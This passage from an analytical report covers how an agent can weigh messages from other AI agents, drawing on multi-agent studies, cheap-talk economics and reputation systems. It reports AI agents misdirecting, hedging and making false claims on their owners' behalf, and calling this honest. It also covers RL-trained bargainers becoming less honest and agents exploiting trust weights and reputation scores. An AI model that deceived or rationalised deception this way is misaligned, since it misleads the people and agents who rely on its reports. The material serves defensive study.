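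Agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Some of these shared errors may come from the answer key, which was a majority vote among people who often disagreed about the sentences. But models also share errors on questions with less debatable answers. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

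Giving better senders more weight does not solve this. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and also tried a standard statistical method for combining judges, but these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Even the effective number can understate the risk that all the agents are wrong at once, because it uses only the average correlation between pairs. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, about 2.5 times the share that the correlations between pairs predicted. That is only 17 problems, but if the pattern holds more widely, there are some mistakes that asking more agents will not reveal.

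A receiver can get more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 in Hossain's tests. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent models from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were wrong more often. The mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models in the table scored 93.3% on their own.

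### Confidence as a weight

A sincere agent can warn the receiver when it is unsure. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method based on this idea, called CP-WBFT (confidence-probe-based weighted Byzantine fault tolerance). Each agent gives an answer with a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts the answer of any neighbour that is more confident. Finally, the group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence, using the number of supporters only to break ties.

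In one example, six agents answer 18 to an arithmetic problem with a confidence of 0.005, and one answers 6 with a confidence of 0.656. The group chooses 6, the correct answer. Zheng's team reports that the method tolerates a fault rate of 85.7%, or six faulty agents out of seven. The classical limit for Byzantine faults is less than a third of the agents.

The two figures describe different problems. The classical limit applies when a faulty component can do anything, while Zheng's "Byzantine" agents were just weaker models trying to answer correctly. In one version, the strong agent was GPT-4o-mini and the six weak ones were GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers tested only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also objects that the method assumes faulty agents report their confidence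 honestly, when an attacker would simply claim to be certain.

For sincere agents that assumption is reasonable, so CP-WBFT is better understood as a way to handle honest error. It still depends on confidence tracking accuracy, and how well confidence does so depends on how it is obtained. The best results came from a probe trained on the agents' internal activations to recognise correct answers. With this probe and every agent connected to every other, all seven agents ended up with the right answer to every question. When the agents stated their own confidence in the same network, average accuracy rose from 70% to 90% in arithmetic, but only from 26% to 30% in judging whether requests were safe. When they stated their own confidence in a star network with a weak agent at the centre, average accuracy on the safety task fell from 17% to 4%. A receiver dealing with another owner's agent will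 usually have only the agent's stated confidence.

With this method, one overconfident agent can lead the whole group to a wrong answer. Suppose six agents have the right answer and honestly report 80% confidence, while a seventh is wrong and reports 95%. If they are all connected, the six adopt the seventh's answer.

Logarithmic weights are less fragile because the weights of agreeing senders add up, but they have a similar weakness. A sender that claims to be 99% sure gets a weight of 4.60 if the receiver accepts the claim. If such claims prove true only 70% of the time, the weight should be 0.85. At 4.60, this one sender outweighs three independent senders that disagree with it, each reporting 80% confidence and right that often, although the actual odds are about 27 to 1 in favour of the three.

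Bertalanič and Fortuna found extreme overconfidence in every model and setting they tested. Debate also made stated confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. Their agents saw the most confident peer's answer first and tended to follow it, so the most overconfident agent could gain extra influence.

The receiver can correct for this if it records how often the sender is right at each level of confidence. If a sender has been right 70% of the time when it said it was "99% sure", the receiver should read "99% sure" as 70%. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) reports that raw confidence scores often failed to show which of two agents knew more. Recalibrating the scores raised the accuracy of one pair of models from 80.1% to 83.5%. The correction has to be specific to the subject, since an agent's confidence may be accurate in arithmetic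 but not in security.

### What a receiver can do, and at what cost

The simplest remedy is a warning. Becker and colleagues added one sentence telling agents that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage and the group decided by voting, the warning recovered up to 18 points of accuracy. It caused no significant loss when the passage was true. But the warning that Robinson and colleagues tested made agents ignore a good deal of good advice. The results may differ because Robinson's adviser always knew the right answer, so agents lost more by ignoring it.

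Becker's team also added a verifier agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote. This never improved accuracy, probably because the other agents had already chosen their answers by then.

A receiver can also ask for observations instead of conclusions. "I read three of the twelve files and found no network calls" is more useful than "This package is safe", because the receiver can see what the sender did not check. Observations can also reveal that two senders relied on the same source, such as an audit, in which case the receiver should count their messages as one.

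The drawback is that the receiver has to do more of the thinking, which it may have delegated because it lacked the time or skill. The receiver should also ask for facts rather than arguments. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's arithmetic test, teams of Qwen agents did worse when shown their peers' reasoning about the problem (58.8%) than when shown reasoning about unrelated problems (63.2%).

If a sender is reliable on only some subjects, the receiver can give its messages less weight on the others. *Remember and Reweight* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar approach within debates. Each agent looks up past debates that resemble the current one, checks how often each peer was right when it took a similar position, and marks that peer's message as high or low confidence. With Qwen2.5-7B on economics questions where most agents began with a wrong answer, this method and the memories it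 retrieved raised accuracy from 17.6% in ordinary debate to 29.4%. The gain over all questions was smaller, with an average score of 60.7% compared with 59.3% for sampling one model several times and taking a vote.

The method needs someone to mark past debates right or wrong, and each lookup takes extra time. Jin's team also warns that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce the mistakes.

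Discounting a sender is usually better than excluding it. If four agents share a mistake and the receiver gives each a quarter of the normal weight, together they have only as much influence as one agent, and the receiver can still use what they get right. Jin and colleagues compared their method with one that removes messages rated as unreliable. The removal method scored lower on average than ordinary debate with all three models in the main comparison, and Jin and colleagues suggest that it discarded useful information. Like stakes, exclusion also penalises honest mistakes, and it may drive away a sender that is valuable on other subjects. But discounting leaves some of the error in place, so it is a poor choice where a single bad installation would be a disaster.

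The best response to a sincere but mistaken agent is to send it corrections, because it can then find the source of its error and stop misleading other agents. A lying agent already knows its message was false, so it learns at most that the receiver is checking. If the error comes from a shared database or model, one repair fixes it for every agent that uses that source.

Corrections don't always work, though. In Becker's debates with five agents, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one, even though they could read the others' messages. A correction can also be wrong, and an agent as fragile as Ministral-3-8B might give up a right answer because of it. The receiver should therefore send its evidence with the correction. If the sender keeps no memory between conversations, the correction has to go to the sender's owner.

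### Reversing a sender that is usually wrong

Some senders do worse than chance. An agent might misread the output of a security scanner and report "safe" when the scanner has found a problem. If it is right only 20% of the time about both safe and malicious packages, reversing its messages makes them as informative as those of a sender that is right 80% of the time. With more than two possible answers, a reversed message is less informative because it is only evidence against one of them.

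The danger is that the sender may change. Suppose its owner repairs the fault and the sender is now right 95% of the time. A receiver that keeps reversing its messages will be wrong 95% of the time, and would do better by tossing a coin. If p is the chance that the repair has already happened, reversing is right with probability

0.8 × (1 − p) + 0.05 × p,

which falls below one half once p exceeds 0.4. Sincere senders are especially likely to change in this way, because they and their owners want to get things right. A receiver that sends corrections back makes the change more likely still, so it should not correct a sender and go on reversing it.

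Any weight that a receiver sets once and never revisits carries a similar risk. Abedini and colleagues set trust weights from ten warm-up questions and then froze them. When the stubborn agent answered those questions correctly and then argued for wrong answers, its success rate against GPT-5 mini agents was 83%, compared with 19% without trust weights. Continuing to check a random fifth of the questions lowered the rate to 35%.

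A safer rule is to let a sender's weight fall to zero but no further. The receiver loses the information it could have gained by reversing the sender's messages, but if the sender recovers, its messages do no harm before the receiver notices. The receiver must still check a few of the messages it ignores to find out whether the sender has improved.

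## Agents that are accurate but self-serving

A sender that has accurate information and never lies can still be a poor source if its interests differ from the receiver's. How much the receiver can learn from it depends mainly on how large that difference is.

### What a biased expert can convey

The standard model of this situation comes from two economists, Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Imagine a receiver that needs somewhere between 0 and 100 servers and asks a hosting company's agent how many to rent. The agent knows the right number but would like the receiver to rent more. Its message is non-binding cheap talk. In the best-known version of the model, the right number is a fraction θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the receiver rents a fraction x, then

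receiver's loss = (x − θ)²

sender's loss = (x − θ − b)².

The sender's favourite choice is always higher than the receiver's by b, the sender's bias. Both sides know b.

When b is 0.1, reports cannot stay both precise and honest. If the receiver believed the reports, a sender that knew the right fraction was 0.5 would report 0.6. If the receiver then subtracted 0.1 from every report, the sender would add 0.2 instead. Subtracting a seller's average exaggeration, as Gómez and his co-authors did, therefore fails against a sender that expects it.

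A vague report can last. Suppose the sender says only whether θ is below or above some cut-off c. The receiver's best choice is then the middle of the range it has heard, which is c/2 after "below" and (1 + c)/2 after "above". A sender whose θ is exactly c has to find these two choices equally good, or senders just to one side of the cut-off would give the wrong answer. Its favourite choice, c + b, must therefore lie halfway between them:

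c + b = (1 + 2c) / 4, so c = 0.5 − 2b.

When b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and the receiver rents 15 servers after hearing "below 0.3" and 65 after hearing "above 0.3". If the receiver needs 29 servers, the sender would like it to rent 39. Because 39 is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, the sender truthfully says "below 0.3".

A third message would not work, because each range must be 4b wider than the one below it, and three such ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if b is less than 1/12, or about 0.083. Once b reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to zero and the sender says "above" whatever it knows.

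| Sender's bias (b) | Messages that survive | Receiver's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 6 servers |
| 0.025 | 4 | 9 servers |
| 0.1 | 2 | 18 servers |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 29 servers |

(The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.) These are the best results the sender and receiver can reach. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course that there is always another outcome in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it.

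A sender's trust weight should therefore fall as the conflict of interest grows, even if the sender knows everything. Estimates of honesty and accuracy don't capture this, because the sender with a bias of 0.1 is always right and both of its messages are true, so it would score 1 on each. If the receiver accepted an exact figure because of those scores, the sender would start to exaggerate. The message that goes against the sender's interest is also more precise, since "below 0.3" leaves a range of 30 servers and "above 0.3" leaves 70. This fits the earlier result that statements against interest keep their weight.

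The sender loses from this too, because its average loss is the receiver's average loss plus b². It would be better off if it could prove what it knows.

### When silence is bad news

If the sender can prove its claims, the receiver can learn a lot from what the sender leaves out. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and return the box, but it can be vague. If it says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If it says nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

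Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal data but not misreport them. The buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. By the same reasoning, if the publisher's agent could easily prove that its package does not copy passwords but mentions only three clean installs, the receiver should assume that the package copies them.

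Unravelling requires claims that are easy to communicate and check, which agents' claims often won't be. In another of Grossman's examples, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Grossman's substitute for proof is a warranty against something the buyer can observe later, such as a breakdown. A seller that offers less than full cover then appears to be hiding something.

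Full unravelling also requires the receiver to know that the sender has the information. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are sometimes inconclusive. When such a seller finds that its package is bad, it stays silent and looks like a seller whose test was inconclusive. If half of all packages are good and 40% of tests are inconclusive, a silent seller's package has a 29% chance of being good, compared with zero under full unravelling. If only 10% of tests are inconclusive, the chance is 9%. The receiver should still count silence against the sender, but less heavily when the sender is more likely to lack the information.

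But a silent sender can't always hide what it knows by appearing ignorant. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender that investigates in secret and can misreport only to a limited extent. In equilibrium, the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender discovered.

Milgrom's result also assumes that the receiver can detect any withholding. A buyer can see how many apples a box might hold, but a receiver that hears about three clean installs doesn't know how many installs there were in total. An agent may also keep quiet because its owner's contract requires secrecy. It would look exactly like an agent with something to hide, so a receiver that always assumed the worst would punish it for keeping a confidence.

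### Private information in bargaining

These models assume that both sides reason perfectly about each other, which language models don't. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five language models haggle over groceries, each against a copy of itself. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the small Qwen3.5-9B. The buyer's highest acceptable price was always above the seller's lowest, so a deal was always worth making. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. Each model played 320 games, 80 in each of four conditions: both sides knew both limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each knew only its own.

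GPT-5.2 then rated the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. When only one side knew both limits, it was mostly misleading, averaging between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. The uninformed side was slightly too trusting. It scored between 2.2 and 2.7 for credulity, on a scale where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 4 meant trusting completely.

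The uninformed side nevertheless won most of the surplus, which is the gap between the two limits. Theory predicts the reverse. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70% of the surplus and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68%, whereas two fully informed sides split it roughly evenly. Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side set a demanding starting price and the informed side made concessions towards it.

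These results don't show that credulity is harmless. The uninformed agents seem to have done well because of the prices they asked for, not because they saw through the messages, and only a dollar or two was at stake. The study also can't show whether a dishonest model earns more than an honest one. Each model played only against itself and almost every game ended in a deal, so every model averaged about half the surplus.

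A second experiment came closer to answering that. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus. Training the buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus and the buyer's honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller raised prices by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method, and lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72. With the more effective method, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. When one model learned both roles by playing against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour and fewer games ended in a deal, which cost the two sides together up to 14% of the surplus.

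In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' example, training changed only the agents' prices, and their messages stayed as bland and friendly as before. A receiver that searched the text for signs of deception would have found little. The judge saw the prices as well as the messages, so part of the fall in honesty may reflect only tougher bargaining. A receiver still has good reason to give less weight to an agent whose owner trained it to maximise profit.

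### Misdirection that agents call honest

Agents with something to hide often avoid stating falsehoods. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate the other players without being caught. The impostors mostly hedged and evaded, and rarely lied outright. They hedged and evaded more under pressure, but this seldom helped them win. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, an old model, so current models may be better at it.

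In *Trilemma*, the simulated office where two personal agents hid why their employees were avoiding a colleague, misdirection was also more common than false claims. Taraz and colleagues, who could read the private reasoning of most of the models, counted an agent as misdirecting only if its reasoning showed that it was replacing the real reason with a presentable one. About half of the 66 agents that met this test then reasoned that the substitution was acceptable, often calling their behaviour honest because they had invented nothing.

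Agents that made false claims did the same. Twenty of them noted in their reasoning that a claim was false before making it, but 18 of the 20 talked themselves out of the objection, and 12 came to treat the claim as true. It is hard to say whether a sender that does this is lying or mistaken. If asked whether it was being honest, it would probably say yes and mean it.

Telling agents never to lie on their employee's behalf didn't help either. About three in ten still made false claims, and more than a third still misdirected. The number that made a false claim without acknowledging it in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16 out of 100. The difference is small, but the instruction may have led some agents to make false claims without first doubting them.

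Instructions to keep secrets had a larger effect. Without such instructions, 71% of agents revealed that their employee wanted to avoid the colleague, and 59% deceived, either by making false claims or by misdirecting. Some agents both revealed the secret and deceived. With the standard instruction, 29% revealed it and 76% deceived. With a strict instruction, 1% revealed it and 69% deceived. Most owners will want their agents to keep some things private, so a receiver should expect some misdirection even from agents that mean it no particular harm.

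A further test gave one agent a ready-made excuse. A colleague offered the employee a four o'clock meeting that clashed with the one she wanted to avoid. GPT-5.6 Sol cited the four o'clock meeting as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs, although agents with no motive to avoid anyone usually just asked to move it. Checking the calendar would not have exposed the excuse, because the meeting really was there. In the main experiment, 11 of 20 GPT-5.6 Sol agents had made no deceptive statement. The excuse test had stricter secrecy instructions, which may explain part of the change. Kimi K3 deceived in every case in the main experiment but rarely used the excuse.

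### Narrowing the conflict

The most direct remedy is to give the sender a share in the receiver's outcome. Suppose the hosting company agrees to terms that make its loss s times the receiver's loss plus (1 − s) times its original loss. The sender then prefers the choice θ + (1 − s)b, so equal weights halve its bias. A sender with a bias of 0.25, which could convey nothing, would then have a bias of 0.125 and could tell the receiver whether it needs more or fewer than 25 servers. A refund for servers that the receiver rents but doesn't use would bring the sender's interests closer to the receiver's. Such terms work only if someone measures the outcome and the agent acts on the terms. The agent may ignore them if its owner has told it to sell as much as possible.

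A receiver that can't change the sender's interests can ask only about matters where those interests agree with its own. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, of a seller with two products and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, though it does have a reason to lie about whether either is any good. The buyer makes a purchase half the time without advice and two-thirds of the time if the seller says which product is better, and both sides gain from the advice. But the seller is honest only because it is indifferent between the products. Wolitzky doubts that such advice would stay honest if the seller slightly preferred to sell one of them, so even a slightly larger commission on one product might decide which one it recommends.

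The receiver can also let the sender choose, within a limit. With a bias of 0.1, the best rule is to let the hosting agent pick any number of servers up to 90. It will order 10 too many most of the time, but it will use everything it knows, and the receiver's typical error falls from 18 servers to 9. With a bias of 0.25, where the agent's messages alone are useless to the receiver, a limit of 75 cuts the error from 29 to 20. The receiver has to commit to the rule. With a bias of 0.1, it can infer from an order for 60 that it needs only 50, and if the agent expects it to cut orders, the agent will exaggerate them. An owner can build this commitment into the receiver's software. The rule suits disagreements about how much to buy, but letting a publisher of malware choose would be disastrous.

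### Asking for what was left out

Specific questions make it harder for a sender to mislead by omission. If another agent had asked whether the four o'clock meeting could move, the sender could no longer have relied on its true but misleading excuse. It would have had to admit that the meeting could move, refuse to answer, or say something false that might count against it later. Similarly, a receiver can ask the publisher's agent whether the package reads stored passwords, how many machines it was tested on, and what happened on each. From the last two answers, the receiver can learn how many results to expect, which it needs to know before it can treat a missing result as a bad one.

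Open questions may work less well. In the main *Trilemma* experiment, the agent chairing the discussion kept asking for "the actual obstacle", and most agents named a substitute. Taraz and colleagues deliberately designed the experiment to press agents for explanations, because an agent that could state a preference without explaining it would have had no need to mislead. If the receiver only needs to know whether a sender objects, not why, it may get more honest answers by not asking for reasons.

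### Consulting senders with opposed interests

A second sender may reveal what the first one hides, but only if its interests differ in the right way. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) extended Crawford and Sobel's model to two senders. Both know the truth, and the second hears the first's message before sending its own.

If both senders want the receiver to choose too high a number, the receiver does best to consult only the less biased one. In one example, the biases are 0.025 and about 0.11. The receiver's typical error is 9 servers if it asks only the less biased sender and 18 if it asks only the other. If it asks both and neither knows about the other, the error stays at about 9. But if they know about each other and the receiver uses both messages, the error is at least 16. The less biased sender can then exaggerate slightly, knowing that the other, which wants an even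 higher number, won't contradict it.

Opposed biases work much better. Suppose the first sender wants the number to be too low and the second wants it to be 0.1 too high. The receiver follows the first sender's suggestion unless the second objects, and an objection counts only if it proposes a number at least 0.2 higher. If the true number is 0.5 and the first sender suggests it, the second would prefer 0.6 but could get no less than 0.7 by objecting. Since 0.7 is no better for it than 0.5, it agrees. If the first sender suggests 0.4 instead, the second can object and get the 0.6 it wants. Lying would leave the first sender with a higher number than telling the truth, so it tells the truth.

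The threat works when there is room for an objection, here when the right number is below 0.8. Above that, the receiver learns only that the number is high. Its typical error over the whole range is less than 3 servers, compared with 18 when it asks only the second sender. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal can reveal everything.

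All this depends on the receiver knowing both biases and on both senders knowing the truth. A sincere but mistaken objection would move the receiver to the wrong number. The senders also must not collude, so two agents with the same owner are a poor choice. At least one sender must be moderate rather than what Krishna and Morgan call an extremist, a sender whose bias is so large that it would always prefer the most extreme choice. Two extremists reveal nothing, whether the receiver consults them together or separately.

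When a question has several dimensions, the receiver can also ask each sender only about the aspect that its bias doesn't affect. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that two senders can then reveal everything about the question, however large their conflicts with the receiver. Suppose the receiver has to decide how many servers to rent and how many hours of technical support to buy. The server company cares only about selling servers, and the support company cares only about selling support. The receiver can ask each company about the other's product, because neither has a reason to lie about that.

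This arrangement tolerates occasional errors because the two reports concern different things and can't contradict each other. It fails if both biases lie along the same line, even in opposite directions. It can also fail if the choices compete. For example, if the receiver has a fixed budget, the server company gains by understating how much support the receiver needs, since that leaves more money for servers. Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi showed that such limits can rule out full revelation, although the receiver may still learn something. In a laboratory test with people, Lai, Lim and Wang found in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2015) that two senders conveyed more information than one. How much more depended partly on whether each sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given dimension.

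For a yes-or-no question such as whether to install a package, the obvious opponents are the publisher and a competitor. They are likely to be extremists, since the publisher gains from "safe" and the competitor from "unsafe" whatever the truth is. Their opinions alone would cancel out, but they become useful if the receiver accepts only evidence it can check. The publisher will show the three clean installs, and the competitor has a strong incentive to find and show the line of code that copies passwords. If the competitor can access the code, the receiver doesn't have to guess what the publisher left out.

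## How agents exploit reputation, and the defences

A receiver often has to judge a sender it has never dealt with. It can ask agents that have dealt with the sender, or look up the ratings they left. But a rating is itself an unverifiable message, and the agent that gave it may be lying or mistaken.

### Spreading trust through a network

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed a way to combine ratings from strangers in file-sharing networks, where some members deliberately supplied fake files.

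Each agent scores the others it has dealt with by subtracting bad dealings from good ones, and counts a negative total as zero. It then divides its scores by their sum. Every agent therefore has exactly one unit of trust to share out, and can't give its friends a million points each. Ratings from trusted agents count for more:

trust in k = sum over raters j of (trust in j × share of j's trust given to k).

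The definition is circular, so the system starts with a rough guess and applies the formula repeatedly until the results stop changing.

Suppose an auditor, A, gives 80% of its trust to B and 20% to X, which once gave A a few good answers. B gives all its trust to A. X gives all its trust to an accomplice, Y, and Y gives all its trust back to X. Trust that reaches X and Y never leaves them, so after enough rounds they hold all of it. EigenTrust prevents this by sending a fixed fraction of all trust in every round to a few agents that the designers trusted from the start. If A is the only such agent and the fraction is 20%, the scores settle at 0.41 for A, 0.26 for B, 0.18 for X and 0.15 for Y. Y still gets more than half of B's score, although only its accomplice has vouched for it. If A gave X no trust, X and Y would score zero however highly they rated each other.

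In simulations where 40% of members were malicious and rated each other highly, EigenTrust cut the share of fake downloads from about 87% to about 10%. Honest members' mistakes accounted for many of the remaining fake downloads.

EigenTrust uses one score to judge both the files an agent supplies and its ratings of others. Kamvar and colleagues assume that agents that supply honest files will also rate others honestly. They tested an attack in which "spies" supply only genuine files and then give all their trust to accomplices that supply fakes. With about 500 genuine uploads, the attackers got around 5,000 fake files downloaded, twice as many as when each attacker mixed genuine files with fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues likewise found that EigenTrust performs poorly against an attack organised by two kinds of malicious member. An honest agent can also supply good work but rate others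 poorly. For example, an agent that writes excellent code may be bad at noticing that someone else's package copies passwords.

### Checking witnesses against later experience

Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, give each witness a record of its own. A witness reports how many of its dealings with a sender went well and how many went badly, and the receiver turns these counts into an estimate with the beta rule. The receiver then looks at earlier occasions when this witness gave a similar estimate, and at how its own later dealings turned out. From these it calculates ρ, the probability that the true success rate lies in the same band as the witness's estimate. (The bands are 0.2 wide.) Finally, it moves the estimate towards 0.5, which represents complete ignorance:

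adjusted estimate = 0.5 + ρ × (reported estimate − 0.5).

It makes the estimate less certain in the same way, so a witness gains little by claiming thousands of dealings unless its past reports have proved accurate.

Suppose two witnesses each report 18 good dealings and two bad ones, which gives an estimate of 0.86. After ten similar reports from the first witness, nine of the receiver's own dealings went well. This gives a ρ of 0.68, so the receiver treats the report as about 5.3 good dealings and 1.1 bad ones, which lowers the estimate to 0.75. After ten similar reports from the second witness, only four of the receiver's dealings went well. That witness's ρ is 0.002, so the receiver practically ignores the report and its estimate stays at 0.50.

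In simulations with 20 witnesses, half of them liars, TRAVOS made smaller errors than a rival method that discards opinions far from the average, and it improved with experience. When every witness lied, both methods did worse than a receiver that assumed 0.5 for everyone. When half of the witnesses lied and the receiver had only ten past dealings with each, consulting them was for a time worse than relying on direct experience alone.

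TRAVOS takes the accuracy position towards witnesses. It uses the same formula to discount a liar, a careless observer and an honest witness whom the sender treats unusually well. It therefore has the same weakness with witnesses as the accuracy position has with senders. A witness may report faithfully on a hundred sellers and lie about the one that competes with its owner. A receiver that knew about the rivalry could doubt the witness's complaints about that seller but still give full weight to any praise, because praise would go against the witness's interest.

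FIRE, which Dong Huynh, Nicholas Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt published in 2006, takes evidence from the receiver's own experience, witnesses, roles and references. Evidence from roles consists of rules such as "agents with the same owner as mine are usually reliable". References are ratings that a sender collects from past partners and shows to the receiver, as a job applicant would. They help a receiver that can't find any witnesses, but the sender will leave out the bad ones. The basic version of FIRE assumes that agents are honest when they exchange ratings.

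### How agents cheat

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists several kinds of attack on ratings. Agents can give false ratings to promote accomplices or damage competitors. In a Sybil attack, one owner creates many fake identities and rates itself through them. An agent with a bad record can start again under a new name. An agent can also build up a good record in order to betray those who come to rely on it.

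Software makes fake identities very easy to create. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. A receiver that counted each agent as an independent witness would be badly misled, even though running many agents isn't misconduct in itself. Language models also make fakes harder to spot. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single agent that runs fraudulent listings under several identities and words each listing differently, so a search for copied text would probably miss them.

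A sender with a bad record has an incentive to rejoin under a new name whenever newcomers start with a higher score. Under the beta rule, a sender that lied in nine of its ten messages has a score of 2/12, or 0.17, but would have 0.50 under a new name.

Betrayal by a trusted sender is harder to prevent because the sender's good record is genuine. Ten true messages give a sender a beta score of 11/12, or 0.92. If it then tells one lie that ruins the receiver, its score falls only to 11/13, or 0.85. An honest newcomer with four true messages scores 5/6, or 0.83, so the receiver would still prefer the betrayer. Eleven more true messages would bring the betrayer back to 0.92. EigenTrust has the same weakness. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that it does not deal with a member that sends a virus once in every hundred requests.

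### What the defences cost honest newcomers

One defence is to forget old evidence. If the receiver multiplies all its old counts by 0.9 whenever it marks a new message, one lie after 100 true messages lowers the sender's score from 0.92 to 0.83, instead of from 0.99 to 0.98. But an honest sender can never score above 0.92, and a newcomer scores 0.88 after ten true messages instead of 0.92. Forgetting also erases lies, and if evidence fades with time as well as with use, an honest agent that works only occasionally may never build up a record.

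The receiver can also weight each message by the amount at stake. If the ten true messages involved $1 each and the lie involved $100, the score falls to 11/112, or 0.10. This punishes the lie but doesn't prevent it. To prevent it, the receiver has to risk less on any message than the sender would lose by damaging its reputation. An honest newcomer has little reputation to lose, so it gets only small jobs and builds its record slowly. Weighting by stakes also punishes a sincere error on the $100 message as heavily as a lie.

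Making new identities expensive to buy or slow to gain trust deters both fake identities and fresh starts. A lie that gains $10 is not worth telling if detection forces the sender to buy a new identity for more than $10 or work for a long time at low trust. Honest newcomers face the same burden, which *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* treats as an inherent social cost of cheap pseudonyms. A refundable deposit costs them less, though they may still lose it through a mistake. To help newcomers, EigenTrust reserves a tenth of downloads for members with no reputation, but Kamvar and colleagues point out that an attacker with thousands of identities could take nearly all of these.

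Established honest agents pay for the defences too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a market where the platform never learns whether a listing is true and sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. A strong flat penalty for complaints left honest sellers with 91% of their normal sales, and the beta rule left them with 96%. Yang's team proposes a penalty that applies only above an allowance:

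penalty = c × (1 + λ × reputation) × (complaint rate − allowance).

The allowance is slightly more than the complaint rate an honest seller would expect. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers check trusted sellers less, so each complaint about a trusted seller probably reflects more deception. With λ at 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation is penalised 4.6 times as heavily as one with none. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule. A liar who calculated perfectly could mislead about 2% of buyers while staying within the allowance. The platform also has to guess how quickly scrutiny falls as reputation rises, since it can't observe which buyers were misled.

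### How reputation changes what senders say

Even when no ratings are faked, a sender that knows it has a reputation may change what it says. Economists have studied three such effects, each of which makes a different kind of evidence less reliable.

In *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), Joel Sobel considered a receiver that doesn't know whether a sender is a friend or an enemy. A friend tells the truth. An enemy also tells the truth while little is at stake, to keep the receiver listening, and lies when it gains the most from lying. Suppose the receiver thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender is an enemy, and that an enemy would tell the truth about the first ten small matters. Ten true messages don't change that 50%, because a friend and an enemy are equally likely to send them. The sender's reliability on the important message is therefore 0.5, although its beta score is 0.92. If enemies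 lied about one small matter in ten, the same record would raise the chance that the sender is a friend to 74%.

Sobel's effect undermines a reliability score and any honesty score based on past conduct. The receiver would learn more from knowing what the sender stands to gain this time.

Scoring advisers on their motives can lead well-meaning ones to lie, a problem Stephen Morris described in *Political Correctness* (2001). Suppose half of all advisers are biased and call every package safe, while the other half are well-meaning and know the truth. Half of all packages are safe. If an adviser says "safe", the chance that it is well-meaning falls from 50% to 33%, because biased advisers say it more often. If it says "unsafe", it is certainly well-meaning. A well-meaning adviser that expects to give more important advice later may therefore call a safe package unsafe to protect its credibility.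 If well-meaning advisers do this for half of all safe packages, a warning is no longer conclusive, because it is only twice as likely for an unsafe package as for a safe one (a likelihood ratio of 2).

Rewarding senders for appearing unbiased can make benevolent ones less honest. It also weakens the case for giving full weight to statements against a sender's apparent interest, since the sender may make them to look unbiased.

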